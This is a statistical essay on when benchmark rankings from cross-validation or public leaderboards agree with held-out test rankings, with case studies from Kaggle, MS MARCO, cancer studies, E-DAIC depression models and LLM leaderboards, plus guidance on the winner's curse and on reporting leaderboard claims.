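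The last step tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. Take a submission that makes a certain number of mistakes on the whole test set, and divide the test set at random into parts of the original sizes. The p-value is the probability that the accuracies on the two parts differ by at least as much as the real public and private accuracies do. For overall accuracy $a$, the typical difference is

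$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{a(1-a)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{public}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{private}}}\right)}.$$

A gap of the same size can be clear evidence of a difference in one contest and plausibly due to chance in another. The insurance contest had 59,657 public and 139,199 private cases, and leading accuracies of about 55%, so a gap of 1 point is four standard errors. The speech contest had only 3,171 public cases and 155,365 private ones. At an accuracy of 85%, a gap of 1 point would be about 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large 12% of the time.

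### Why the p-values are hard to interpret

If chance were the only cause, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among the four largest competitions, only one had a roughly even spread across all submissions. The other three had too many small p-values. P-values were smallest among the top 10% of submissions and largest among teams' first submissions. Overfitting would produce this order, because teams make their first submission before getting any feedback.

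However, the test assumes that each submission has its own random split, when all submissions to a contest share one. If the public part happens to contain slightly harder cases, thousands of similar models will score a little lower on it, and all of them will have small p-values for the same reason. Together, these p-values are closer to a single observation than to thousands of independent ones, so they look like much stronger evidence than they are.

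Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this effect in a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photos. They had the submitted predictions, so they could split the 8,400 private cases into random halves and recompute every score. Over 20 such splits, most of the top 50 submissions tended to score better on the same half. The actual gap between public and private scores was within one standard deviation of what random splitting produced. Scoring all submissions on the same random split solves the problem with the p-values, but it requires results for individual cases, and Roelofs and colleagues had only total scores.

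On a very large test set, even a negligible gap becomes statistically significant, so a useful report gives the size of the gap as well as its p-value.

### Where the large gaps were

In most contests, the average public score across all submissions was within 2 points of the average private score, and it was below about as often as above. In five of the 34 accuracy competitions, the public average was more than 2 points higher. One was the robot contest with the faulty split. Two others had private test sets of 100 and 209 cases, and a fourth had a public test set of 90. The fifth had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so its effective size was far smaller.

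Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting was rarely substantial, usually lowering accuracy by less than 1 point, and that shifted data may be the more pressing problem. They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting. They found a similar pattern in the 86 competitions scored by measures other than accuracy, but could not calculate error bars for them.

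These findings are about scores. The researchers deliberately left out changes in rank because, when many submissions have nearly equal scores, chance alone can move them by hundreds of positions. The results are good evidence that people rarely overfit a large hidden test set by much. They don't show that the leaders on the public board stay ahead on the private one, and they provide little evidence that overfitting is also small on test sets with fewer than a hundred cases.

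A more recent overview, Bönisch and Losaria's *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), covers fifteen years of competitions. The authors took the absolute difference between each participant's public and private scores and divided it by the range of public scores in the contest. The average was about 5% to 10%. This measure can't separate the three causes. Absolute differences are positive even when only chance is at work, and a single terrible submission widens the range and makes the gap look smaller. The contests that stood out are more informative:

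- In a contest on brain tumours, participants had only about 310 samples, and their scores were barely distinguishable from guessing. Chance could explain most of the gap.
- In the Optiver contest on share prices, the private scores came from real market data collected after submissions had closed. Public scores approached perfection while private scores hardly improved, which suggests overfitting to the public data, a change in the market or both.
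- In the M5 contest on Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this raised their public scores. Sales didn't rise in June 2016 as they had in earlier years, and some of the top 100 public teams fell far down the ranking. Teams that had relied on cross-validation without such multipliers did better.

The M5 case involves both tuning and a shift in the data. The multipliers fit a real trend in the public period, so they might have worked if that trend had continued.

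### A public leader in the Higgs competition

The 2014 Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge is a clearer case of overfitting to a leaderboard. Nearly 2,000 participants tried to identify which simulated particle collisions had produced a Higgs boson. Lubos Motl's team was first on the public leaderboard but finished eighth according to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, 2020), or seventh according to Marot, Rousseau and Xu (*Towards impactful challenges*, 2023).

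A fall of six or seven places could easily be chance in a close contest, but here other evidence suggests overfitting. Marot and colleagues report that Motl had described on his blog a script that automatically submitted slightly altered versions of his solution five times a day, the platform's limit, in search of a higher public score. Each participant had to choose how many collisions to select, and the organisers later recomputed the scores for every possible choice. The team's public score had a sharp peak at one choice that did not appear in its private score.

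The winner, Gabor Melis, had a much flatter public curve and credited his success to careful nested cross-validation, which chooses settings and estimates performance on separate cases. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin report that his first place was secure in a later bootstrap analysis, and that the second and third teams could have swapped places but were both well ahead of the fourth.

### How the Ladder limits feedback

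A leaderboard that publishes every score can leak enough information for an attacker to raise their public score without a model, as Blum and Hardt demonstrate. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. The vote adds up the small advantages over chance that the kept lists have on the public cases. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 public cases, the final list should score about 61% on the public cases but still 50% on the private ones.

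Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, a participant can receive at most about a hundred new scores, however many submissions they make. The other replies show only that the submission was not clearly better, so a script like Motl's would have few small fluctuations to exploit.

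For $k$ submissions and $n$ public cases, the Ladder's error in reporting the best true score so far is at most proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. An ordinary leaderboard's error under attack can be proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. A practical version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

When Blum and Hardt applied this version to the photo contest, the rankings hardly changed, with only a few small swaps among the top ten. They suggest that the Ladder may also explain why overfitting is often mild, since people who keep a change only when it clearly raises their score behave much as the Ladder would make them.

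The Ladder can't protect a development ranking, because researchers can compute cross-validation scores as often as they like. It also doesn't make the test set larger, so two nearly tied teams can still finish in the wrong order.

### MS MARCO: a stable leader overtaken on 45 queries

Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, tested the stability of two leaderboards of search systems, one for finding short passages and one for finding whole documents, by drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples of the public queries. The leader came first in 72.7% of samples on the passage leaderboard and 91.2% on the document leaderboard, and neither leader dropped below third place in any sample.

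The researchers found similar results when they randomly split the document queries into two halves. About 5% to 8% of system pairs changed order between the halves, which corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.83 to 0.89.

Every system on the document leaderboard had also processed 45 private queries, which didn't count towards its public score. When the researchers took bootstrap samples of these queries and used the benchmark's own relevance labels, the leaderboard's top system ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the metric. With more detailed labels from the TREC evaluation, it ranked fifth or sixth.

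The small number of private queries could explain this by itself. There were 5,793 public queries and only 45 private ones, so standard errors on the private set are about $\sqrt{5793/45} \approx 11$ times as large. A leader that comes first in 91.2% of draws is roughly 1.4 standard errors ahead of its closest rival. On 45 queries of the same kind, that lead shrinks to 0.12 standard errors, and the rival would win about 45% of the time. If we estimate the leads over the next few systems from how often each came first, the four closest rivals alone would move the leader's average rank to about 2.7. With about forty systems on the leaderboard, an average rank between third and sixth is not surprising.

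A direct check would be to repeatedly draw 45 public queries at random and record the leader's rank in each draw. If the leader usually ranks between third and sixth, chance is enough to explain the private result.

Craswell and colleagues also doubt that the leader had overfitted. Its institution had made only two submissions, while the most active had made 12, and the rules allowed each group no more than two per month. But they point out that groups can overfit collectively by sharing code and copying what works on the public queries. With 45 private queries, a moderate amount of collective overfitting would be impossible to detect.

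There is also some reason to suspect a shift in the data. The TREC assessors chose queries of medium difficulty and rated many documents per query on a four-point scale, whereas the benchmark's own labels mark roughly one relevant document per query. Some competing systems may also have trained on earlier TREC labels, which would help them in a ranking based on TREC labels. A shift would fit the leader's lower rank under those labels, but a change of one to three places on 45 queries is too small to establish one.

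### Cross-validation across cancer studies

In medical research, cross-validation can give a very stable ranking that doesn't hold for other hospitals. Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014) studied this problem with eight collections of breast cancer data, each with gene measurements and survival times for about 100 to 500 patients. Parmigiani (2018), in *Validation and Replicability of Prediction Algorithms in Oncology*, presents their comparison of two ways to rank six learning methods:

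- Ordinary cross-validation trains and tests within one study, and they averaged the results over the eight studies.
- Cross-study validation trains on one study and tests on another, and they averaged the results over all 56 ordered pairs of studies.

One simulation used 1,000 sets of eight studies that resembled real ones. It scored models by the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients for whom a model correctly predicts which patient will be the first to have an event such as a relapse or death. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was about 0.8 in cross-validation but only 0.55 across studies.

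Scores can drop without affecting the ranking, as the new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed. In these simulations, however, some methods lost more than others. Cross-validation ranked CoxBoost second in all 1,000 simulations, but it most often came fifth across studies, which was also its true rank for prediction across studies. Ridge regression, the best method across studies, also came first in every cross-validation.

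The simulated data had known true risks, so the researchers could also compare each ranking with the correct one. Cross-validation rankings had a median Kendall coefficient of 0.6 with the correct ranking for new patients from the same study, but only 0.1 for patients from other studies. Cross-study validation reached around 0.5 or more for both.

Cross-validation had therefore ranked the methods fairly well for patients like those in its data. Its consistent rankings didn't show that the order would hold in other studies, and adding more patients from the same studies wouldn't have helped. Choosing the wrong method would have made little practical difference, since the true average scores across studies ranged only from 0.546 for the worst method to 0.564 for the best.

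Cross-study validation requires several studies. With a single official test from a different population, researchers can see that the rankings differ but not how much populations usually vary. In the breast cancer data, two of the eight studies gave results close to random guessing, both when used for training and when used for testing. If one of them had been the official test, every method would have seemed little better than guessing.

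### Which pattern points to which cause

The first step is to score both sets with the same software, because a difference in scoring can look like chance, overfitting or shifted data. The second is to compare the observed agreement with the range produced by random splits of the same sizes. If it falls within that range, chance is enough to explain it.

If it falls below the range, the best way to separate overfitting from shift is to use a reserve, a random group of development cases set aside before any tuning. The reserve comes from the same population as the rest of the development data, but nobody has tuned to it.

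| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Agreement is within the range from random splits, and most discordant pairs are close in score | Chance |
| Agreement is below the range, and the reserve gives a ranking like that of the official test | Overfitting to the development data |
| Agreement is below the range, the reserve gives a ranking like that of cross-validation, and even configurations that nobody tuned on the test change order | Shift |
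| Agreement is below the range, and later submissions improve on the official test but not on the reserve | Overfitting to the official test |
| All scores fall by similar amounts but the order stays the same | A harder test, with no effect on the ranking |

Without a reserve, researchers can compare heavily tuned configurations with lightly tuned ones. Suppose the heavily tuned ones lose 6 points between cross-validation and the official test, and the lightly tuned ones lose 2. A harder test would explain a loss common to both groups, so the additional 4 points suggest overfitting to the development data. The evidence is weaker if the heavily tuned configurations also use a different kind of method, because a shift in the data could affect that method more.

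The causes can also occur together, as in the M5 contest, and a small test set makes all of them hard to detect. Agreement within the range therefore doesn't show that the two populations are the same.

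## An audit of 96 depression-detection models on a 56-person test

E-DAIC, the collection of depression interviews, has an official test of only 56 people, and its test data differ by design from its development data. In May 2026, Ishikawa and Duke used it to compare the cross-validation and official-test rankings of 96 configurations. Their wider audit also examines how well depression models transfer to other datasets and how strongly text models react to talk about symptoms.

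### The interviews and the official split

E-DAIC contains 275 interviews with American adults, all conducted by an animated character called Ellie. A human operator in another room controlled Ellie in 189 of them, and software alone did so in the other 86, according to Lin (2026), *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. Before the interview, participants filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that rates eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. Participants with a total of 10 or more are classified as depressed.

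The official split comes from a 2019 competition on recognising emotion and health from sound and video. The organisers put only autonomous interviews in the test set, to learn how the absence of a human operator affects automatic assessment (Ringeval, Schuller and colleagues, 2019, *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*). The other 30 autonomous interviews are in the development data.

| | Development data | Official test |
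|---|---|---|
| Participants | 219 | 56 |
| Autonomous interviews | 30 (14%) | 56 (100%) |
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 65 (30%) | 21 (38%) |
| Women | at least 87 (40%) | at most 18 (32%) |

The difference in depression is unremarkable, since a random split would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time. The organisers also tried to keep the mix of ages and genders the same, but they could not do so for gender. Matching the overall share of women would have required 21 women in the test set, and only 18 had autonomous interviews.

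Some of the distributed labels are wrong. *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (2024) lists 20 participants who have a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more but are labeled not depressed. With the distributed labels, the test set has 17 depressed participants, the number Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026) give in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*. In *SIGMA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 21 from the questionnaire totals. Ishikawa and Duke appear to use corrected labels, because their results for the whole dataset include 86 depressed participants, which matches the count from the questionnaire totals.

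### The configurations and their score

The 96 configurations are all the combinations of eight input bundles, two poolers and six learners. An input bundle is what the model receives, such as text or sound. A pooler condenses the segments of an interview into one fixed-length description, and a learner turns this description into a prediction.

Ishikawa and Duke ran five-fold cross-validation on the 219 development participants with three random seeds, and scored the same configurations on the 56 test participants. The score is macro-F1, which treats the two classes as equally important. For each class $c$, with $TP_c$ the number of people correctly assigned to it, $FP_c$ the number wrongly assigned to it and $FN_c$ the number of its members the model missed,

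$$F_{1,c} = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{1,\text{depressed}} + F_{1,\text{not depressed}}\right).$$

A model that classified all 56 test participants as healthy would have an accuracy of 62.5% but a macro-F1 of 0.38, because its F1 for the depressed class would be zero.

Suppose a model finds 13 of the 21 depressed participants and raises 8 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.619 for the depressed class and 0.771 for the other, so its macro-F1 is 0.695. Correctly identifying one more depressed person would raise its macro-F1 by about two points, to 0.717. The four people in the test set whose labels differ could therefore easily change the order of closely matched models.

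Opitz and Burst (2019) warn in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that some researchers compute macro F1 with a different formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The choice of formula can change the ranking of classifiers. For another E-DAIC model, the audit's published counts give 0.686 with the formula above and 0.692 with the alternative. Ishikawa and Duke report 0.686, so they use the formula above.

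### How far the rankings agree

The last column of the table shows what we would expect on average from two unrelated rankings of 96 models. These values are not from the audit.

| Measure | Audit | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of the scores | 0.637 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.704 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.488 | 0 |
| Discordance rate | 25.4% | 50% |
| Official-test rank of the cross-validation winner | 20 | 48.5 |
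| Cross-validation rank of the official-test winner | 41 | 48.5 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0 | 0.09 |
| Top-5 overlap | 1 | 0.26 |
| Median absolute rank shift | 15.5 | 28 |
| Rank-1 frequency of the official-test winner | 32.3% | |
| 95% rank range of the official-test winner | 1 to 19 | |

The rankings clearly agree to some extent. If the 96 models were independent, the 95% interval for the Kendall coefficient would be 0.38 to 0.58. They are not independent, because each input bundle appears in 12 of them, each learner in 16 and each pooler in 48. But even if they carried only as much information as 20 independent models, the interval would be 0.21 to 0.70, which still excludes zero.

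Overlaps of zero in the top three and one in the top five are on the low side, but not startling. Unrelated rankings would share none of their top three 91% of the time, but an overlap of zero is also compatible with a fair amount of agreement. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, roughly what the rank correlations imply, the rankings would share on average about one model in the top three and two in the top five. They would still share none of the top three about a third of the time.

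The winners' positions are more unusual. Under the same normal model, the cross-validation winner would come 20th or lower on the test about 12% of the time, and the test winner would come 41st or lower in cross-validation only about 2% of the time.

### A good half and a bad half

The winners' positions are easier to explain if the configurations fall into two groups. Suppose 48 of them are clearly better than the other 48, both rankings separate the two halves perfectly, and the order within each half is random. The next table compares this case with the normal model. We calculated both columns of predictions ourselves.

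| Measure | Audit | Normal scores, correlation 0.7 | Two halves, random within each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Top-5 overlap | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Median absolute rank shift | 15.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Chance that the cross-validation winner is 20th or lower on the test | | 12% | 60% |
| Chance that the test winner is 41st or lower in cross-validation | | 2% | 17% |

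The two-halves case predicts almost the same correlations as the normal model but fits the winners' positions better. A Spearman coefficient of 0.70 could therefore arise even if cross-validation only separates the good half of the configurations from the bad half. In that case, cross-validation would help researchers reject weak configurations but not choose among the rest.

The real groups are probably less neat, but configurations could plausibly divide in this way according to whether they use text. Tang and colleagues trained a newer system, SIGMA, on the same split and measured how closely its predictions agreed with participants' PHQ-8 totals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It scored 0.746 with text alone, 0.002 with sound alone and 0.016 with video alone. If the audit's configurations without text were similarly weak, much of the correlation would come from the difference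 between them and the configurations with text.

Recomputing the correlation among only the configurations that use text would show whether this is the case.

### What the 32.3% means

To measure how stable the winner was, Ishikawa and Duke drew 4,000 bootstrap test sets from the 56 test participants. The official-test winner came first in 32.3% of them. They describe this figure as the probability that the configuration is "truly rank-1", but how often a model comes first does not give that probability when models are nearly tied.

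We calculate that if twenty configurations were equally good and made independent errors, the one that won the test would still come first in about a third of the bootstrap draws on average. The audit's 32.3% is therefore compatible with a tie among a large group of leaders, but doesn't prove one. As Wiesenfarth and colleagues note, failing to find a significant difference may only mean that there were too few test cases.

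Near-copies of the winner may also have lowered its rank-1 frequency by sometimes ranking first instead. Adding up the rank-1 frequencies for each input bundle would show whether one bundle is a safer choice than the winner's 32.3% indicates.

The rank range of 1 to 19 is harder to misread, and it is wide for a top-ranked model. In *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024), a comparison of algorithms for outlining organs in medical images, the best and worst models had fairly stable bootstrap ranks, while ranks in the middle varied more. Ranks also varied more on an official test of 59 cases than on the full 743-case dataset it came from.

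Both the frequency and the range leave out the variation from training, so they understate the uncertainty about the configurations.

### Differences in how the two rankings score a model

Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring procedure. On the official test, Ishikawa and Duke average fifteen models for each configuration, one for each combination of fold and seed. In cross-validation, a participant's prediction can only come from models that were not trained on that person, so there is only one model per seed.

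Averaging helps most when a configuration's models differ a lot from one training run to the next, because their errors then partly cancel. It adds almost nothing when the models are nearly identical. A configuration with an unstable learner, such as a small neural network, could therefore rank higher on the official test than in cross-validation, even if both sets of participants came from the same population.

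Macro-F1 also depends on the cut-off for classifying a participant as depressed. In the ranking comparison, the cut-off is a predicted probability of 0.5 for every configuration. If a model's probabilities are generally a little lower for the test participants than in cross-validation, it will miss more depressed people and its macro-F1 will fall, even if it ranks participants from least to most depressed equally well.

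Lin's results show how large this effect can be. He created 880 automatic raters by giving 11 language models different instructions and answer formats, and had them rate the operator-controlled interviews. Among the raters that ranked participants by depression reasonably well, those with almost equal ranking ability typically differed by 28 percentage points in the share of participants they flagged.

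Corrections for this bias did not always work on the autonomous interviews. When Lin subtracted each rater's average error on the operator-controlled interviews, the typical share flagged in the autonomous ones fell from 51% to 23%, well below the true 34%. The audit's configurations are trained models, so their cut-offs may be more stable than the raters'. Repeating the comparison with the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would show how much of the reordering comes from the cut-off.

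### Noise and shift in the same comparison

A 56-person test could produce this level of disagreement by itself. Suppose two configurations typically give different answers for a fifth of the participants. The difference between their macro-F1 scores then has a standard error of about 6 points on the official test and 3 points in cross-validation, ignoring the noise from training. What this does to the correlation depends on how much the configurations truly differ:

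- If their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, noise alone would reduce the correlation between the two sets of scores to about 0.70. This is close to the audit's result, so no shift would be needed to explain it.
- If the standard deviation is 8 points, noise alone would leave a correlation of about 0.85, and something else would have to account for the rest.

Both values are plausible for a grid that mixes strong and weak inputs, and the audit's summary of the rankings doesn't include the spread of the scores.

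The shift is also likely to affect some configurations more than others. E-DAIC's transcripts are supposed to contain only the participant's words, but Tang and colleagues found that some of the interviewer's turns remain. The median share of these turns was 12.7% in the test set, 7.4% in the training set, and 6.6% in the development set. Leaving them in made every version of SIGMA that used text less accurate. This would affect configurations that use text but not those that rely only on video.

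Text models may also be more sensitive to what Ellie asks. In another part of the audit, Ishikawa and Duke compared symptom-heavy and symptom-light passages from the same participants. The text model's predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy passages, while the audio model's was practically the same on both. If the autonomous Ellie leads people to talk about symptoms more or less often than the human operators did, the text configurations' predictions should change more than the audio ones.

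Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found a reversal on the same split in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. They trained one version of a language model only on the participants' words and another only on the interviewer's. The participant version scored slightly higher on the official development set (macro-F1 of 0.67 against 0.65) but much lower on the test set (0.40 against 0.56).

The reversal is consistent with a shift between the training and test data, since a human operator chose most of the training questions and none of the test questions. But it could also be noise, because a gap of 16 points is less than two standard errors if the two versions disagree on 40% of the test participants. The researchers had also picked the best variant of each version on the development set, which inflates the development scores.

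The official test isn't harder for every model. SIGMA's area under the ROC curve was 0.89 on the official test and 0.76 on the 56-person development set, even though the researchers had used the development set to choose the model's settings. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

Overfitting to the test is a less likely cause within the audit, because Ishikawa and Duke ran a regular grid instead of repeatedly adjusting one configuration. They may still have inherited some overfitting if earlier researchers favoured certain inputs or learners because those had scored well on these 56 people. During the 2019 competition, the organisers hid the test labels and allowed each team only five submissions, but researchers can now compute test scores themselves.

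Ishikawa and Duke acknowledge that the official split contains a shift, and they don't attribute the instability to random folds alone. They conclude only that the fine-grained order on this test isn't safe to read literally, and that a narrow lead at the top is not strong evidence that a model is consistently better. This holds whether the instability comes from noise, a shift or both. We would need to know the cause to make the stronger claim that cross-validation is a poor way to choose depression models.

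### Runs that would separate the causes

The *E-DAIC Depression Database* manual from USC ICT, the institute that distributes the data, lists the operator-controlled interviews as sessions 300 to 492 and the autonomous ones as sessions 600 to 718. Three further experiments on the existing 275 interviews would be particularly useful.

1. **Random tests of the same size.** Measure the noise ceiling within the development data, with 56 random participants as the test and the other 163 for cross-validation. Each repetition takes 1,440 training runs (96 configurations, five folds and three seeds). If a Kendall coefficient of 0.49 is common in these tests, noise is enough to explain the audit's result.
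2. **Two tests that differ in the interviewer.** Set aside 86 operator-controlled interviews, rank the configurations by cross-validation on the remaining 103, and test them on both the 86 set aside and the 86 autonomous ones. If agreement is consistently lower on the autonomous interviews, the two populations differ in a way that affects the ranking. Since only 18 of the autonomous interviews are with women, the operator-controlled test should also contain 18 women and 68 men. Otherwise, a difference between men and women could look like an effect of the interviewer.
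3. **The same scoring on both sides.** Score single models on the official test as well as the average of all fifteen. If the single models' ranking is much closer to the cross-validation ranking, averaging caused part of the disagreement.

More computing cannot make up for the second experiment's small sample, because every repetition would use the same 86 autonomous interviews, only 29 of them with depressed participants. The experiment could reveal a large effect of the shift, but it could not distinguish a small one from the peculiarities of those 86 people.

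## What low agreement means for leaderboard claims

Whether noise or a shift explains the audit's result, its winner did get the highest score on the official test. Authors who report a first place usually want readers to conclude more than that. Four claims often run together:

- The model scored highest on this test.
- It would also score highest on a new test of the same kind.
- The method behind it is better than rival methods.
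- The field has advanced.

Each claim needs different evidence, and low agreement between the development and official-test rankings weakens some of them much more than others.

### The highest score on this test

The narrowest leaderboard claim is that a model had the best score on a particular test set. It requires only that the authors scored every model on the same cases with the same software, that the labels are correct, and that no test data leaked into training. Low agreement between cross-validation and official-test rankings can't make this claim false, and neither can a low rank-1 frequency, the share of bootstrap draws in which the winner comes first. In Ishikawa and Duke's audit, the official-test winner ranked 41st in cross-validation and came first in only 32.3% of bootstrap draws, but it still had the best score of 96 configurations on the 56 people in the test set.

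However, because of the winner's curse, the winning score is a poor forecast of how the model will do on other people.

Suppose 96 models all have a true accuracy of 75% and take the same 56-case test. Each score has a standard error of 5.8 points, but the luck that the models share doesn't help any of them overtake the others. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the best of $m$ equally good models scores on average about

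$$p + e_m\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal values, 2.49 for 96 models. A correlation of 0.7 means that any two models differ on about six of the 56 people. The square root is then 3.2 points, and the best score averages $75 + 2.49 \times 3.2 \approx 83\%$. With independent errors it would be about 89%.

The next table gives the average best score for other numbers of models and cases, with the same true accuracy and correlation.

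| Equally good models | 56 cases | 500 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.9% | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| 96 | 82.9% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 78.4% | 76.1% |

On a new test, the winner's expected accuracy is 75%, and its chance of winning again is 1 in 96. The winner's curse appears even without overfitting or cheating, when the labels are secret and each model is tested only once.

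The winner's curse is smaller when the models truly differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. If the true scores have standard deviation $t$ and the noise specific to each model has standard deviation $s$, the winning score is too high by about $e_m s^2/\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ on average. For the audit, a standard error of 6 points for the difference between two configurations gives an $s$ of 4.2 points. With a $t$ of 5 to 8 points, the official-test winner's macro-F1 would be 5 to 7 points too high.

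### The highest score on a new test

Authors who claim that a model would win again need to show that its lead is large compared with the noise in the score difference. A low rank-1 frequency is direct evidence against the claim, but a high one supports it only weakly because near-ties can produce it by chance. Authors therefore also need a valid confidence set for the model's rank.

Low agreement with cross-validation is less direct evidence. If a test winner did badly in cross-validation, luck probably accounts for more of its test score than if it had done well. But if the cross-validation and official test data come from different populations, cross-validation is a worse guide to new tests of the official kind, and a bad cross-validation result is weaker evidence of luck.

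*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the winner's curse and how secure first place was on 14 benchmarks for language models ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art"). Five belong to SWE-bench, where AI systems fix real software problems, and three to Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service. Four are versions of LiveBench, a set of tasks such as coding and following instructions, and the other two use an AI judge to score the answers. Each benchmark has 50 to 988 tasks and 7 to 208 models.

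The method is a version of the m-out-of-n bootstrap and needs only the published results for each task:

1. Draw $m = N^{0.9}$ of the $N$ tasks with replacement, using the same draw for every model. This means 268 tasks out of 500, or 33 out of 50.
2. Rank the models on the draw, and record how far the model in each position scores above its own score on the full test.
3. Average this excess over 5,000 draws and multiply it by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because the draws are noisier than the full test. The result estimates how much luck inflates the score in that position.
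4. Take the central 80% of each model's positions as its rank interval.
5. Go down the leaderboard and add models to the leading tier for as long as the rank intervals of all its members have at least one rank in common.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | After adjustment | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
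| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. Twelve benchmarks had more than one model in the leading tier. On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first in a February 2026 snapshot. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%.

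Tau2 Airline has 50 tasks, so it is about as small as the E-DAIC test. Xu and colleagues attribute 3.1 points of the leader's score to luck, and five of the seven models share the leading tier. All seven fall into a single tier when the rank intervals cover 90% of the draws instead of 80%.

The leader of Tau2 Telecom looks much safer if tasks are treated as independent, finishing first in 94.3% of draws. That figure dropped to 75.5% when the researchers let all the tasks in a category vary together. The benchmark has only three categories, too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows how much the stability of first place can depend on assuming independence.

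To check the adjustment, they randomly divided each benchmark's tasks into halves 200 times, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The adjustment reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, while an ordinary bootstrap left 0.46. The typical error of a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the method removes the average bias but not the rest of the noise. It can also subtract too much from a clear leader. For two simulated models 10 points apart, the true inflation was below 0.01 points, but the average adjustment was 0.18.

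The leading tier can include systems whose rank intervals exclude first place, so it should not be read as a list of possible winners. On SWE-bench Verified, the 13 members' intervals all include sixth place, but the fourth-placed system's interval runs from 2 to 13. The tier's size also depends on the chosen level, rising to 24 systems with 95% intervals. Unlike the confidence sets from csranks, these intervals are not guaranteed to contain all the true ranks at once.

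### A better method

A test of finished models can't establish which method is better, however many cases it has. To compare methods, Varoquaux, in *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, recommends varying every arbitrary choice, including the data splits and random seeds, and measuring the share of runs in which one method beats the other. Authors should claim an improvement only if that share exceeds a chosen threshold.

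Authors should report the mean as well, since the two measures can disagree, as they did for BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They also need to tune the competing methods properly. Varoquaux warns that poorly chosen settings routinely lead to invalid conclusions.

Low agreement does the most damage to this claim, because cross-validation is itself evidence about methods. Suppose a configuration leads a rival by 8 points on the official test but trails it by 4 points in cross-validation, and the standard errors of these differences are 6 and 3 points. If both sets of people come from the same population, the cross-validation result deserves four times the weight, because weights should be proportional to one over the squared standard error. The combined estimate is

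$$\frac{4 \times (-4) + 1 \times 8}{5} = -1.6 \text{ points},$$

with a standard error of about 2.7. The official-test winner is therefore probably no better than its rival. If the populations differ, averaging the two results makes little sense, and the authors have to say for which population they think the method is better.

A low rank-1 frequency matters less for a claim about a family of methods, because several variants of one method may be splitting the first-place finishes.

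### Progress in the field

A field can make progress even when no one can tell which method is best. If twenty tied models all beat the best method of five years ago by 10 points, their order doesn't matter. The evidence for progress is a gain over earlier methods that exceeds the noise, appears on several datasets and is large enough to be useful. A low rank-1 frequency doesn't affect this evidence, and low agreement affects it only if old and new methods also change places between the two rankings.

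Rising leaderboard records are weaker evidence of progress than they seem, because new records also occur by chance. If equally good models are scored on the same test one after another, the $k$-th model has the best score so far with probability $1/k$, ignoring ties. Over 96 models, these probabilities add up to about four new records after the first model.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck had inflated the leaders' scores by 0.9 points, and they point out that seven of the increases were smaller than that. Such a small increase is poor evidence that the new leader is better than the last one. The total gain over the year is stronger evidence of improvement. Because the median increase was 0.8 points, the seven largest alone add up to at least 5.6 points, far more than the estimated inflation.

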